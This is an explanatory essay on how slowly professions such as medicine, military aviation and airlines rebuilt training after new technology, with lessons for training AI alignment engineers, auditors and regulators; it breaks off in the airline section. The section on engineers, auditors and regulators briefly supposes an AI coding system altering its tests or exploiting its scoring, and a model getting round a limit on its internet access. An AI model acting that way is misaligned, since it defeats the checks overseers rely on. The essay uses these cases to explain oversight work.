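# How fast professions have rebuilt training after disruptive technology, and what that means for AI

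## How training lag is measured, and who would oversee AI

Training lag is the time between a tool's arrival in ordinary practice and the date when its users must be trained in it. Doctors went through such a lag after laboratory science entered medicine in the late nineteenth century, and surgeons did after keyhole operations began to spread in the late 1980s. The lag can end only after schools, examiners and licensing bodies change what they do, which has often taken decades. Advanced AI raises the same problem for every profession that uses it. The problem is harder for the people needed to build AI systems safely, check the companies that build them and write the rules, because they have few of the schools, examinations and licences on which older professions rely.

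### How a profession controls training

According to *Professional Licensure Organizational Behavior and the Public Interest*, the main controls are state licences, certification by professional associations and accreditation of educational programmes, and professions have traditionally sought exclusive control of each. A licence is legal permission to practise. A certification is a credential that the law may or may not require. Accreditation is an outside body's formal approval of a school or training programme. The system also includes the curriculum, the entry examination and continuing education (courses that practitioners take after they qualify). Change can stall at any of these points.

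Teachers who know the new subject can rewrite a curriculum sooner than a legislature can rewrite a law. *Integrating AI Education in Disciplinary Engineering Fields* (Schleiss, Johri and Stober, 2024) lists obstacles to teaching AI in engineering faculties, including resistance among colleagues and a lack of staff expertise, money and computing equipment. A faculty can add a course, work the material into existing courses, or create a new degree. Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg created a bachelor's degree in AI engineering, and teachers wrote about half of its modules from scratch. The faculty's culture was resistant at first, and the degree depended on outside money, which paid for most of the staff.

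Accreditors move more slowly, partly by design. ABET, a US federation of professional societies, accredits engineering and computing degrees. Under its *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual* (2026), a society drafts the criteria for a subject, a commission votes on them, the public has at least 180 days to comment, and another body gives final approval. Reviewers examine each accredited programme in full at least once every six years.

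New accreditation criteria for degrees in artificial intelligence and machine learning, which no university has to offer, are due to take effect three years after work on them began. ABET named CSAB, the society that leads on computing degrees, to draft the criteria in October 2024 (CSAB, 2025). The draft went out for comment on 24 October 2025 (ABET, *Proposed Changes*), and ABET's commission approved it in July 2026. CSAB (2026) lists the final vote for 6 November and the start for autumn 2027. A wider proposal would require all accredited computing degrees to cover the responsible use of AI. It entered a year of public comment only in July 2026, and CSAB expects final action in autumn 2027. A programme that had its full review in autumn 2026 could then wait until 2032 before reviewers check it against the new wording.

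Engineering took even longer. ABET began revising its criteria on student outcomes and curriculum in 2009 and was still seeking public comment in January 2016, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers' *Proposed Accreditation Changes Released for Comment* (2016). The changes took effect with the 2019–20 accreditation reviews.

These criteria matter to a career because a licence often depends on a degree from an accredited programme. That link also gives professional associations influence. Blake (2026), in *How Will Trump's New Rule Change Programmatic Accreditation?*, reports that policy experts broadly agree that trade groups have too much influence over some accreditors, which makes degrees longer and more expensive. A federal rule due in July 2027 will stop accreditors that need federal recognition from relying on trade associations for money, staff or offices. The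 experts' complaint is about too many requirements rather than late ones, though the same accreditor can have both problems.

Examiners have to show that a test matches the job, and that takes years too. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam that most US states give to new lawyers, set up a task force in January 2018 to redesign it. The conference's magazine, The Bar Examiner (2026), reports that more than 14,000 lawyers answered a survey in 2019 about what newly licensed lawyers do. A committee published draft content outlines in March 2022 and final ones in May 2023, and candidates first sat the exam in July 2026. Part of the wait was for fairness to students, because law school lasts three years and the class that entered in autumn 2023 was the first to start its studies knowing what the new exam would cover. *The Bar Exam Enters a New Era* (Gundersen, 2026) traces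 the redesign to the question of what a competent new lawyer needs to know. Much of the answer came from the 2019 survey, which was conducted three years before ChatGPT was released.

Washington had to cancel its July exam, part of the first sitting, because of hardware and configuration faults, according to Hill (2026), in *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*. On 3 September, 171 candidates sat a makeup exam, and the state offered others admission to practice without one.

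Licensing mostly governs people entering a profession. *Health Law* (2014) describes how US states ensure doctors' competence at entry through tests and minimum education, but usually require no more than participation in continuing education for renewal. A doctor who qualified before a tool existed can therefore use it for decades without sitting an exam on it. Each state also runs its own licensing, so reform spreads piecemeal. Nine jurisdictions adopted the new bar exam in 2023, and another twenty did so in 2024. Continuing education can begin within months because nobody has to approve a new degree first, and it is the only one of these controls that reaches people already at work, but its success is usually judged by attendance.

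### Five dates

Measuring a training lag requires a start date and an end date, and any real case has several candidates for each. This section uses five dates to distinguish them. In the invented example below, bridge inspectors start using an ultrasonic scanner in 1990.

| Date | What it marks | Example | Years since arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Ordinary practitioners, beyond the inventors and a few research centres, use the tool | 1990 | 0 |
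| First organised course | A school, employer or association teaches the tool to a set syllabus | 1994 | 4 |
| Common standard | A recognised body publishes what a trained person must know | 2001 | 11 |
| Requirement | A law, licensing body or accreditor makes the training compulsory | 2008 | 18 |
| Coverage | Most working practitioners have had the training | 2020 | 30 |

The inspectors' association could truthfully claim a four-year response, while an accident investigator could complain that it took thirty. Unless otherwise stated, "training lag" means the time from a technology's arrival to a training requirement, which is eighteen years here. The requirement is the best default endpoint because it usually leaves a dated document, such as a statute or a vote, whereas measuring coverage means counting people, which often nobody does. The drawback is that this measure treats a strict examination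 and a half-day course the same. The start date is also uncertain, since dating the scanner from a 1982 patent would add eight years to every figure.

*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on the delay between medical research and its use and found few that could be compared. Three estimates all came to 17 years but measured different parts of the process, and only one study followed a discovery through to its use in practice. Comparing occupations by dated steps has a more successful precedent in sociology. *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (Wilensky, 1964) examined the history of eighteen occupations and found a typical process by which the established professions had formed.

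### The arithmetic of turnover

A training requirement can take decades to reach a whole profession, even when everyone obeys it. In a profession of constant size where every career lasts 35 years and ages are evenly spread, 1/35 of the workforce, about 2.9%, retires each year and newcomers replace them. If only newcomers have the training, the trained share *t* years after the first trained cohort enters is *t*/35. It reaches half after 17.5 years, and the last untrained practitioner leaves after 35. (The similarity to the 17 years in the medical literature is a coincidence.) If the rule starts with first-year students in a four-year degree, they graduate four years later, so half the profession has the training between 21 and 22 years after the rule.

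The halfway point depends heavily on the assumptions. If people leave at random, at the same 2.9% a year, some trained recruits leave early and the halfway point is delayed to about 24 years. Continuing education, despite its faults, speeds up retraining more than almost anything a school can do. If careers instead stay fixed and one in twenty of the remaining untrained practitioners takes a course each year, the halfway point comes in a little over eight years.

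New training can spread much faster through a young, growing field than through medicine. If a field grows 25% a year and nobody leaves, after three years it has 1.25³, or 1.95, times as many members, so 49% of them joined in that time. If every newcomer has the training, about half the workforce has it after three years.

A shortage of teachers then limits training. In the constant-size profession, 25 of every 35 members have more than ten years' experience, so there are 25 veterans for each person who joined in the past year. In the growing field, only about 11% of members (1/1.25¹⁰) have been there ten years, while a fifth joined in the past year. There are nearly two newcomers for each veteran, and the veterans also have their own work to do. Law and medicine are close to the constant-size case. The field of advanced AI safety is much more like the growing one, so its courses are likely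 to spread quickly but have too few experienced teachers.

### Engineers, auditors and regulators

Three terms describe the work itself. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its developers and users intend. A misaligned coding system, told to make a program pass its tests, might alter the tests. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. An audit is an independent examination, with access to non-public information, of whether a company's claims and practices meet a stated standard. Because an audit must be independent, a company can't audit itself, though it can evaluate its own model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "evaluation" more widely, to include measuring the organisation that runs a model. They define frontier AI as any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best, so the set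 of models that need checking keeps changing.

**Engineers and researchers who understand alignment** build and train the models. To be alignment-literate, they must be able to recognise how a system can fail to pursue its intended aims, test for those failures, and judge the evidence that the system is safe. If a coding model's scores jump after a round of training, for example, an engineer has to find out whether the model writes better programs or has learned to exploit the scoring. She writes new tests, reads a sample of the model's work line by line, and advises whether to continue training.

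**Auditors** come from outside the company and check what it says and does. Brundage and colleagues want them to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction, using model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. Hardly anyone has all the skills this needs, and Brundage and colleagues accept that firms may have to form consortia. For example, if a company states that it tested whether a model could help with cyberattacks before employees began using it, an auditor compares the test records with the dates employees got access, reruns some of the tests on the same version of the model, and questions the person who signed the approval. The auditor must also state how long the conclusion holds, because a change to the model can make it misleading within days or weeks.

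**Regulators** are the public officials who write the rules, decide whether a company's evidence satisfies them, and enforce them. Audits can't replace this work, because an auditor needs a standard to audit against and a company needs a reason to comply. Regulators rarely have to run tests, but they must be able to see when a test fails to answer the question. For example, if a developer reports that a model got round a limit on its internet access, the regulator has to judge whether the company's explanation fits the evidence, what further records to demand, and whether the law allows an order to suspend the model. Government testers, such as those at the UK AI Security Institute, are included here, although testing a model and enforcing a law are different jobs.

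When an engineer becomes an auditor, one group gains a person and another loses one, so the groups can't all grow by recruiting from each other. Brundage and colleagues ask for cooling-off periods on such moves in both directions, to protect auditors' independence, and these would also slow hiring.

### What the past cases can't settle

There are only a handful of past reforms to study. They can show that a lag of a given length has happened, and perhaps why, but one unusual case can shift the average. Most of the cases are American, and the American system is unusual because accreditation is a voluntary peer review outside government and licensing varies by state. A country where one ministry sets both the syllabus and the licence might reform training faster, but a single office could also block reform.

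Selection bias is a worse problem, because an occupation that never required training in its new tool has no requirement date and drops out of the comparison. If six occupations out of ten reform after an average of twenty years and four never do, the recorded average is twenty years, but the true average has no upper limit. Missing fast reforms have the opposite effect and make the lag look longer, since a trade that adapted in two years without a scandal gave historians little to write about. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

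For AI, the occupations missing from the historical record may matter more than those in it. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) described the main theme of his earlier study of occupations as the prediction that very few will ever gain the authority of the established professions. AI auditing could remain one of the many that don't, with courses and certificates but no binding requirement, and we can't estimate how likely that is from the history of medicine or aviation.

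## Medicine and the laboratory, 1870–1930

A doctor in 1870 diagnosed mostly by looking, listening and touching. Thirty years later a competent doctor also had to know what blood, urine and sputum look like under a microscope, and how bacteria cause disease. After the German physician Robert Koch identified the tuberculosis bacterium in 1882, a doctor unsure about a patient's cough could stain a smear of sputum and look for the organism. Doctors without a laboratory needed the new knowledge too. New York City's health department began testing throat swabs for diphtheria in 1893, and a doctor who used the service had to know when to send a swab and how far to trust a negative result.

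American medical schools followed slowly. Abraham Flexner, a schoolteacher with no medical training, inspected them for the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching and wrote the fullest account of them, *Medical Education in the United States and Canada* (1910). According to Flexner, Harvard's medical school first listed the stethoscope in its catalogue in 1868–69, more than thirty years after doctors began using it, and the microscope a year later.

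### Schools that lived on fees

Most American medical schools were small businesses. The lecturers rented a hall, taught with little equipment beyond a box of bones, and divided the students' fees among themselves. The usual course was two terms of sixteen to twenty weeks, with the same lectures in both. The diploma was also a licence, because state licensing boards did not yet exist. The country had 64 schools in 1877 and about 161 by 1904, nearly half of those in the Western world, according to *Abraham Flexner and the reform of American medical education to 1915* (Schmotzer, 1979).

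A school that raised its standards alone lost students to cheaper rivals. Delegates from medical schools and societies agreed in 1827 to lengthen the course and require some Latin and science for entry. Yale even got a law passed, but retreated when the others didn't follow. The American Medical Association (AMA) began in 1846, aiming for decent schooling before entry and a uniform standard for the degree. By Flexner's count, it had achieved neither 64 years later. Laboratories made the problem worse, since a school had to buy the equipment and turn away paying students who couldn't use it. A teacher in Charlotte, North Carolina, told Flexner that his students were "all thumbs" and that apparatus for physiology experiments would be wasted on them.

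### The German model and Johns Hopkins

German universities paid professors to do research as well as teach, and their students worked in laboratories. The German states covered the rising costs. Between 1868 and 1906 Prussia's universities increased their spending on salaries by 141 per cent and on laboratories by 490 per cent, while the number of medical students roughly doubled. Ambitious American graduates went to Germany in growing numbers after the Civil War, and many came home to teach.

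In 1878 William Welch opened a laboratory for pathology, the study of diseased tissue, at Bellevue Hospital's medical college in New York. Francis Delafield set one up the same year for the city's College of Physicians and Surgeons. In 1884 Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore hired Welch to organise a medical school, which opened in 1893. The school admitted only graduates who had studied chemistry, physics and biology and could read French and German. Its laboratory teachers did no outside practice. It had its own hospital, so students could examine a patient in the ward and the patient's blood in the laboratory next door.

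Hopkins could afford strict admission standards because it had an endowment. By 1909 its hospital alone had about $3.6 million in income-producing funds. Harvard began to require a degree in 1901, and by 1909 another fourteen schools required at least two years of college. Most schools had no benefactor or state funding and would have lost money on every student under the Hopkins model.

### The Council and Flexner's visits

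In 1904 the AMA formed a Council on Medical Education, which inspected and ranked the country's medical schools in 1907 (Close, 2014, *The Flexner Report*). *The Revisions of the First Autobiography of AT Still* (Tuscano, Haxton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the council approved only 82 of the 160 schools it surveyed. But doctors had an obvious interest in limiting new competitors, so a verdict from outside the profession would carry more weight with the public. In November 1908 the Carnegie Foundation agreed to conduct its own study and gave the job to Flexner.

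Flexner was not wholly independent of the Council, since its secretary, Nathan Colwell, worked with him on the inspections and the foundation checked his findings against the AMA's records. He visited 155 schools in the United States and Canada and described each by name. At a night school in Chicago, he found that students had dissected nothing between October and mid-April. A school in Chattanooga, Tennessee, advertised a generous supply of the best microscopes but had only one. Several schools had accepted entry certificates from places that did not exist.

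Flexner's main demand was two years of college before medical school. He argued that a doctor needs bacteriology and pathology to understand a sputum test, that these assume anatomy and physiology, and that those in turn assume biology, chemistry and physics. The medical course already filled four years, so students had to learn the last three beforehand, and he thought that three laboratory subjects would take two years. He had some evidence that preparation mattered. The University of Missouri failed 35 per cent of its students when it admitted them from high school "or equivalent", and 12 per cent after it began to require a year of college. In a practical examination on subjects such as urine analysis, students from a school that required college work averaged 77 per cent, against 59 per cent for those from a school that didn't, although the stricter school may have attracted better students.

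Flexner also wanted universities to own the schools and cover their losses, and schools to control the teaching in their hospitals. Under his plan, only 31 schools would remain, graduating about 2,000 doctors a year at first, down from about 4,600 in 1908.

### What made schools comply

Financial pressure did much to change medical schools before any inspector arrived. Flexner estimated that a single laboratory department cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year, and that a sound school of 250 students needed at least $100,000 to $150,000, not counting its hospital. Such a school's fees would bring in about $40,000. Nearly half of the schools had total incomes below $10,000. A school could still make a profit by ignoring the laboratory, but students, examiners and rival schools made that harder each year. A dozen schools closed in the twelve months before Flexner wrote.

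State licensing boards gave the new standards legal force, though unevenly. New York, Minnesota and Michigan required close to a full high school education. Illinois law allowed its board to do the same, but the board let students meet the rule after they had enrolled, often in an informal evening interview, and its examiners had given up written tests because almost everybody failed. Maryland's board had no power over admissions. Students who failed at one school could often move up a year by transferring to another. In 1908–09 the Atlantic Medical College in Baltimore had one first-year student and 31 seniors, all transfers from other schools.

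The boards became more effective when they acted together. In 1912, under pressure from the AMA, two rival confederations of boards merged into the Federation of State Medical Boards, according to a 2022 history of surgical education quoted in National History Day's *Immediate Reform*. The federation accepted the Council's ratings of schools as authoritative. After that, graduates of a low-rated school could be refused a licence in many states, and few students would pay for a diploma that didn't lead to one.

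Foundations gave money to the schools that were likely to survive, and they attached conditions. In 1913 the General Education Board, which John D. Rockefeller had founded, gave Johns Hopkins $1.5 million so that its professors of medicine, surgery and children's diseases could teach and do research full time, without income from private patients. William Osler, Hopkins's first professor of medicine, had already objected in a 1911 letter. He feared that full-time professors would become "clinical prigs" who cared about research and knew little of ordinary practice. *Rockefeller, the Flexner Report, and the American Medical Association* (Ullman, 2025) recounts this among several criticisms. Harvey Cushing, the neurosurgeon who later wrote Osler's biography, also worried that laboratory work would displace work at the bedside.

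Both men disagreed with Flexner about who should teach students to care for patients, though neither opposed laboratories. Neither side had data on which kind of teacher produced better doctors. The foundations' money settled the matter for a time. *The "Full-Time" Teacher* (1920), a British commentary, quotes an American journal's report that full-time staff were "becoming all the rage" at schools that could afford them, and repeats Osler's concern about hospital teachers who turn away from treating patients.

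### Did Flexner cause the reform?

The number of medical schools had already fallen by about a sixth before Flexner published his 1910 report. Many later writers treat the report as the start of the reform, and some credit it directly with closing the worst schools, but the earlier decline is evidence against giving it that much credit.

| Year | US schools | Typical entry requirement |
|---|---|---|
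| 1877 | 64 | Little beyond the ability to pay |
| 1905 | About 160 | A degree at Johns Hopkins and Harvard, but far less at most schools |
| 1910 | 133 | Two years of college at 16 schools, high school "or equivalent" at about 50, and little more than elementary schooling at the rest |
| 1915 | About 95 | One year of college for the Council's top rating |
| 1920 | 85 | Two years of college for the Council's top rating |

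The entry figures for 1910 come from Flexner's 155 schools, a larger group than the 133. The 155 included eight Canadian schools and eight schools of osteopathy, a separate system of treatment based on manipulating the body. Excluding those sixteen leaves 139, and closures during and after his visits can account for most of the remaining difference from 133.

The country lost about five schools a year between 1905 and 1910, seven to eight a year over the next five years, and two a year after that. So closures did speed up after the report. Flexner's study may also have caused some of the earlier ones, since the foundation's president wrote in April 1910 that several colleges had closed or merged their medical departments while it was under way.

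Schmotzer compared the reform before and after 1910, studied the archives of the University of Pittsburgh's medical school, and found little sign that Flexner's report had changed anything. He argues that advances in science started the reform soon after 1900 and that the AMA kept it going. His timing is right, but one school's archive and a national trend can't show how many of the closures after 1910 would have happened without the report. Public criticism alone was probably a weak force. Andrews (2022), in *Reporting versus Reputation*, used Flexner's verdicts on schools to study whether such reports lead patients to change doctors, and found that doctors' reputations were a main obstacle. The report most likely brought forward closures that rising costs had already made probable, and helped donors choose which schools to save.

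### The five dates

Laboratory diagnosis had a training lag of about nineteen years, from 1893 to 1912.

| Date | Event | Years since arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 1893: New York City offers doctors bacteriological tests | 0 |
| First organised course | 1878: teaching laboratories open in New York | 15 years before |
| Common standard | 1905: the Council agrees on a four-year course | 12 |
| Requirement | 1912: the federation of state boards accepts the Council's ratings | 19 |
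| Coverage | About 1933 (an estimate) | 40 |

The order is unusual, because a few schools taught laboratory methods well before most doctors had a use for them. Starting from 1882, when Koch found the tuberculosis bacterium, would make the lag thirty years. The 1912 requirement date is also approximate, since some states were stricter than others well before then. In *The Flexner Report of 1910*, Stahnisch and Verhoef (2012) mention the 1905 standard as a forerunner of Flexner's demands.

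Nobody counted the working doctors who had laboratory training, so the date when they became half the profession is a rough estimate. Flexner's figure of one doctor for every 568 people implies about 160,000 doctors, and about 2,230 died each year. Suppose the 31 schools he wanted to keep had properly trained 2,000 people a year since 1900. By 1916, when students who entered under the 1912 rules were graduating, 32,000 doctors would have had the training and 128,000 would not. If 3,500 trained graduates then joined each year, and all the deaths were among the untrained, the two groups would be equal in size after about seventeen years, around 1933.

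Closing schools did nothing to retrain doctors who already had licences, and it slowed their replacement because fewer people graduated each year. Most surgeons who took up keyhole operations in the 1980s were already licensed, as are most doctors who now use AI, so closing schools would have done little to train either group.

### What the closures cost

Flexner wanted fewer doctors. He argued that the United States had too many compared with Germany, which had one for every 2,000 people, and that the surplus doctors were mostly badly trained men who crowded into the same towns. Burlington, Vermont, had one doctor for every 333 residents, while some villages in New England had none. He thought a well-trained doctor with a small hospital could serve a whole rural district, and that as a last resort the state could pay doctors to work in remote areas. He rejected the defence that cheap schools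 gave poor boys a chance, saying it was an argument for bad schools.

*Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era* (Clay, Miller and colleagues, 2025) estimated how closures affected the supply of doctors between 1900 and 1930. It scored every US county by how close it was to schools that closed, when they closed, and how many graduates they had produced. Closures within 300 miles reduced the number of doctors per head by 4 per cent, even after some doctors had moved and others had put off retirement. Younger doctors became much scarcer. *Medical School Closures and Health Care Market Adjustment* (Clay, Miller and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper that used a 200-mile radius, found that by 1930 the average county had 3 per cent fewer doctors and 10 per cent fewer young ones. The number of practical nurses, who had less training than professional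 nurses, grew faster where schools had closed, which suggests that they took over some of the doctors' work.

Death rates nevertheless fell. The 2025 estimates are that the closures reduced infant mortality by 8 per cent and other deaths by 4 per cent. The likeliest explanation is that patients saw fewer badly trained doctors, though this is an inference, since nobody observed the treatment. The 2023 estimate for infants was only 4.2 per cent, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. The comparison removes fixed differences between counties, but the estimates could still include the effect of cleaner water or milk if these reached the same places at the same time as the closures.

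Averages also don't show who lost access. According to a 2020 article by the economist Carolyn Moehling and colleagues, quoted in National History Day's *The Consequences of Reform*, higher costs kept out the "poor boy" and the "country boy", so fewer new doctors went to the countryside. Stahnisch and Verhoef add that many of the closures were in parts of the rural Midwest and South that already had too few doctors. Flexner was right that a surplus of doctors had not put one in every village, but the supply of new rural doctors still shrank when the cheap schools closed.

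The closures hit Black Americans especially hard. Some accounts say five historically Black medical schools closed and others say thirteen. Both counts appear in Campbell, Corral and colleagues (2020), *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates*, and they cover different periods. Seven Black schools were open when Flexner made his visits. He recommended keeping only Howard, in Washington, and Meharry, in Nashville, and the other five closed between 1910 and 1923. The count of thirteen starts in 1870. It adds seven schools that had closed before Flexner's report, most after only a few years, and counts the University of West Tennessee twice because it moved from Jackson to Memphis in 1907.

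The report was not the only cause here either. Enrolment at the Black schools had been falling since 1906, after the Association of American Medical Colleges began to require a four-year high school diploma, which segregated school systems gave few Black students the chance to earn. The schools were also short of money. But few other medical schools would admit Black students, so the loss was hard to make up. Between the 1940s and the 1960s, Howard trained about half of all African American doctors and Meharry another 40 per cent.

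Campbell and colleagues estimate that the five schools would have produced between 27,773 and 35,315 more graduates by 2019 if they had stayed open and grown. Those totals are probably too high. The five had averaged between three and eleven graduates a year, and the lower projection assumes that each school's graduating class would have grown by 0.9 students a year until it reached 100. That rate is the combined growth of Howard and Meharry, so applying it to each school doubles the average pace of those two. With the same growth rates, a second scenario in which only the two schools still operating in 1912 survive gives 10,587 to 13,403 more graduates.

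## Pilots and reactor operators, 1918–1998

Closing weak medical schools did not retrain doctors who already had licences. Pilots and reactor operators ought to be easier to retrain, because their employers can order them into a classroom and take them off duty if they fail. Yet the US Army took about thirty years to turn its pilots into competent instrument flyers, and American airlines did not have to teach their crews teamwork until twenty years after a crash had exposed the need. In both cases, and in nuclear power after 1979, someone had worked out the lesson before the disaster that made employers act on it.

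### Flying without a horizon

A pilot inside a cloud can't see which way is up, and the inner ear is unreliable. In a long, steady turn the sense of turning fades, so the pilot may believe the aircraft is level while it slides into a dive. Instrument flying means controlling and navigating the aircraft by its dials alone. *The Evolution of Instrument Flying in the U.S. Army* (McIntosh, 1988) follows the Army's progress from the end of the First World War to the Berlin airlift of 1948.

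In 1918 the Sperry Company produced the first turn and bank indicator, which used a gyroscope to show the direction of a turn and a steel ball in a glass tube to show the bank. Army engineers in Ohio improved it in the early 1920s. On 24 September 1929 James Doolittle, an Army pilot on loan to a private foundation, took off, flew a planned course and landed with a canvas hood covering his cockpit and a safety pilot in the other seat. By then airlines were starting to fly mail and passengers routinely at night and in cloud.

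Ordinary Army squadrons did none of this. Budgets were small, the fighters that dominated Army aviation operated in clear weather, and many pilots thought instruments were a crutch for people who couldn't really fly. The problem was also hard to see in the Army's accident records, because investigators had no category for losing control in cloud. In 1921–22 they blamed the weather for 5 per cent of accidents, and either did not investigate or could not explain 55 per cent. Flight surgeons, who ran separate inquiries, blamed the weather three times as often.

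At a medical examination in 1926, a doctor spun Captain William Ocker blindfolded in a rotating chair. Like other pilots, he lost track of his direction and couldn't tell when the chair had stopped. He then put a turn indicator in a box with a viewing hole, watched the needle while the chair spun, and stayed oriented. He offered the same demonstration to any interested pilot. In tests between 1929 and 1932, he found that fewer than 3 per cent of pilots could keep control in bad weather for more than twenty minutes. The Army Air Corps turned down his training course several times. During his campaign he went through a court martial and two sanity hearings, but he kept his career.

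The Air Corps introduced instrument training in mid-1930, after the Navy, the airlines and foreign air forces had done so. Advanced students got about ten hours in the air and two on the ground. There were no manuals, few training aircraft had the instruments, and few instructors knew the subject. Headquarters also told every qualified pilot to fly a minimum number of instrument hours a year, but nobody tested them.

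Civilian flying moved much faster. By 1932, according to McIntosh, commercial pilots had to complete extensive instrument training and pass a strict flight test to get a licence. This was probably because an airline lost revenue whenever cloud grounded its aircraft, whereas an Army squadron could wait for better weather. One airline that took up instrument training after seeing Ocker's evidence cut its weather cancellations to below 1 per cent on some routes.

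### The air mail deaths of 1934

In February 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt cancelled the airlines' air mail contracts after a Senate investigation alleged collusion. He gave the work to the Air Corps, which had ten days to prepare. Most of the 250 or so pilots it chose were lieutenants with less than two years of flying experience, and only 31 had flown more than 50 hours at night, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Air Mail Fiasco* (2008). Only two had 50 hours on instruments. Yet the Air Corps chief, General Benjamin Foulois, assured Congress that he had chosen his most experienced pilots. Mechanics who had never worked with the new instruments installed them in a hurry, sometimes placing compasses where the pilot couldn't see them.

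Three airmen died on practice flights on 16 February, three days before the service began. Ten had died by 9 March. Roosevelt then ordered a halt, and the Air Corps resumed on 19 March with fewer routes, more experienced pilots and better weather. The airlines took back most of the routes in May.

The usual death toll is 12, which is McIntosh's figure and, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *June 1, 1934*, the official one. Some historians count 13, adding Lieutenant John McAlister, a reservist who flew into a ridge in Pennsylvania in poor weather on 5 April. Newspapers at the time called him the thirteenth mail flyer to die, and his parents claimed the payment that Congress voted for the families of reservists who died flying the mail. Crash totals vary too, from 57 in the official record to 66 in McIntosh's account.

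Most of the dead were not carrying mail. Several were practising or moving aircraft between bases, and one drowned when an amphibian came down in the sea off New York. A common count is that five died on mail flights. That would fall to three if Kevin Cook's HistoryNet account is right that two lieutenants who crashed at Cheyenne on 9 March were learning a route. Foulois said that another death, in Texas, had nothing to do with the mail. These distinctions mattered to him because critics were using the total against the Air Corps, but a death while learning a mail route still reflects the same lack of training.

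The mail operation was more dangerous than ordinary Army flying, accounting for about 12 per cent of the Air Corps' flying hours that year but 31 per cent of its fatal accidents. The year as a whole was not extraordinary, though, with 54 deaths in Air Corps flying accidents in 1934, compared with 46 the year before and 47 the year after. The publicity was new. Eddie Rickenbacker, the country's most famous fighter pilot and an executive of a company that had lost mail contracts, called the deaths "legalized murder", and newspapers repeated the phrase. On 9 March, the day four Army airmen died, an American Airlines crash also killed four people and attracted little notice.

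In May 1934, before the operation ended, the Air Corps doubled the instrument training that student pilots received. A War Department committee recommended much more practice at night and in bad weather, and Congress provided more money. From 1935 every pilot had to fly ten hours a year on instruments and pass a flight test every six months.

The urgency didn't last. By the late 1930s the Air Corps had good rules but enforced them poorly, and many pilots still regarded bad weather as a nuisance rather than a condition they would have to fight in. The Air Corps dropped the annual minimum hours early in the Second World War. McIntosh concludes that the Army repeatedly settled for partial measures until an operation forced it to do more.

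### The Link trainer

Practising in an aircraft was expensive, and a mistake in cloud could kill both student and instructor. Edwin Link, a pilot who had worked in his father's organ factory, spent about eighteen months building a substitute. His trainer of 1929 was a small mock aircraft on a pivot. When the student moved the controls, organ bellows filled or emptied and tilted it. Link used the trainer at his flying school, where students reportedly flew solo after two hours in the air, compared with fifteen at rival schools. In 1931 he added a hood and instruments.

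Hardly anybody wanted the Link Trainer for training. During the Depression, amusement parks were the main customers, according to Binghamton University Libraries' *The Blue Box*. In 1934, with the recent air mail deaths in mind, the Air Corps ordered six. Edwin Link had impressed its representatives by flying through darkness and rain to meet them. The Army still owned only forty in 1939, when Britain's Royal Air Force had two hundred.

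The trainer used about five cents' worth of electricity an hour, while a training aircraft burned ten dollars' worth of fuel. It also let students make mistakes safely. In the wartime versions, an instructor at a separate desk watched a duplicate set of instruments, gave directions as an air traffic controller would, and changed the wind without warning. A pen traced the student's route on a chart so that the two could discuss it afterwards. In one model, a student who got lost could run out of fuel, "crash" and try again. Later electronic versions let instructors simulate engine faults that would have been too dangerous to practise in the air.

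The Link also eased the shortage of teachers. From 1939 the Army trained enlisted men as Link instructors, freeing qualified pilots to teach in the air. The Army and Navy had bought 7,316 of the trainers by 1945. The Army's air arm estimated that they saved 243 lives, about $79 million and 15 million working hours a year. This is the buyer's own estimate, and it presumably compares the trainer with real flying, for which the Army might never have had enough aircraft. Even a much smaller saving would have justified the purchase, given the price of fuel.

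### Instrument training in the Second World War

The Army trained fewer than 300 pilots a year during the 1930s. The rate peaked at 102,000 a year in 1943, and the Army had too few people who could teach instrument flying. In late 1942 an Army investigation found lax instrument training, unqualified instructors, and new pilots who lacked confidence in their instruments. Colonel Joe Duckworth, an airline pilot who had returned to military service, complained that the Army treated instrument flying as "uninteresting and unessential".

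The Army was also teaching an obsolete technique. Students learned to use the rudder to control the turn needle, the ailerons to control the ball, and the elevator to control the rate of climb, correcting each in turn, repeatedly. Instructors told them not to picture the aircraft's position, because doing so slowed them down. The artificial horizon, which uses a gyroscope to show the aircraft's position relative to the ground, had made this technique unnecessary. A pilot could see on the instrument that the left wing was low and raise it, much as on a clear day. The Air Corps had started testing artificial horizons in 1930, and they were standard equipment by the early 1940s, but the airlines and the Navy adopted the new method before the Army did. Duckworth borrowed the Navy's course for his own students in 1942, and the Army adopted the method everywhere in June 1943.

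Also in 1943, the Army issued new manuals and opened schools for instrument instructors. Every flying unit had to set up a board of qualified officers, and every pilot had to qualify each year through a twelve-hour flying course, a written examination and a flight test. The best pilots received a green card, which allowed them to fly in worse weather. In 1944 the Army cancelled all existing green cards and made their holders qualify again under tougher rules, which suggests that some boards had been lenient.

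| Year | Instrument hours in the air | Share of student flying time | Hours in the Link trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | About 10 | 5% | 0 |
| 1934 | About 20 | 10% | 0 |
| 1939 | 27 | 11% | 15 |
| 1942 | 30 | 15% | 30 |
| 1945 | 37 | 14% | 25 |
| 1947 | 55 | 20% | 40 |

The hours in McIntosh's account show that training changed gradually. The largest increases came after 1939, and the simulator provided a large part of them. But hours don't measure skill, and the worst complaints about pilots came in 1942, even though students were getting three times as many hours as in 1934.

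The Berlin airlift was a better test. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and American and British aircraft supplied it for thirteen months, often in bad weather. The airlift's accident rate was half that of the rest of the US Air Force. The pilots needed brief route training but no new system of instruction, which is why McIntosh treats 1948 as the end of the process.

### Crews that did not speak up

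By the 1970s airline pilots were expert at handling their aircraft, but they could still crash a plane that was able to fly. On 28 December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. It ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten people. The other crew members knew fuel was getting low. Investigators criticised the captain for not taking in what the crew told him, and the flight engineer for not pressing the point.

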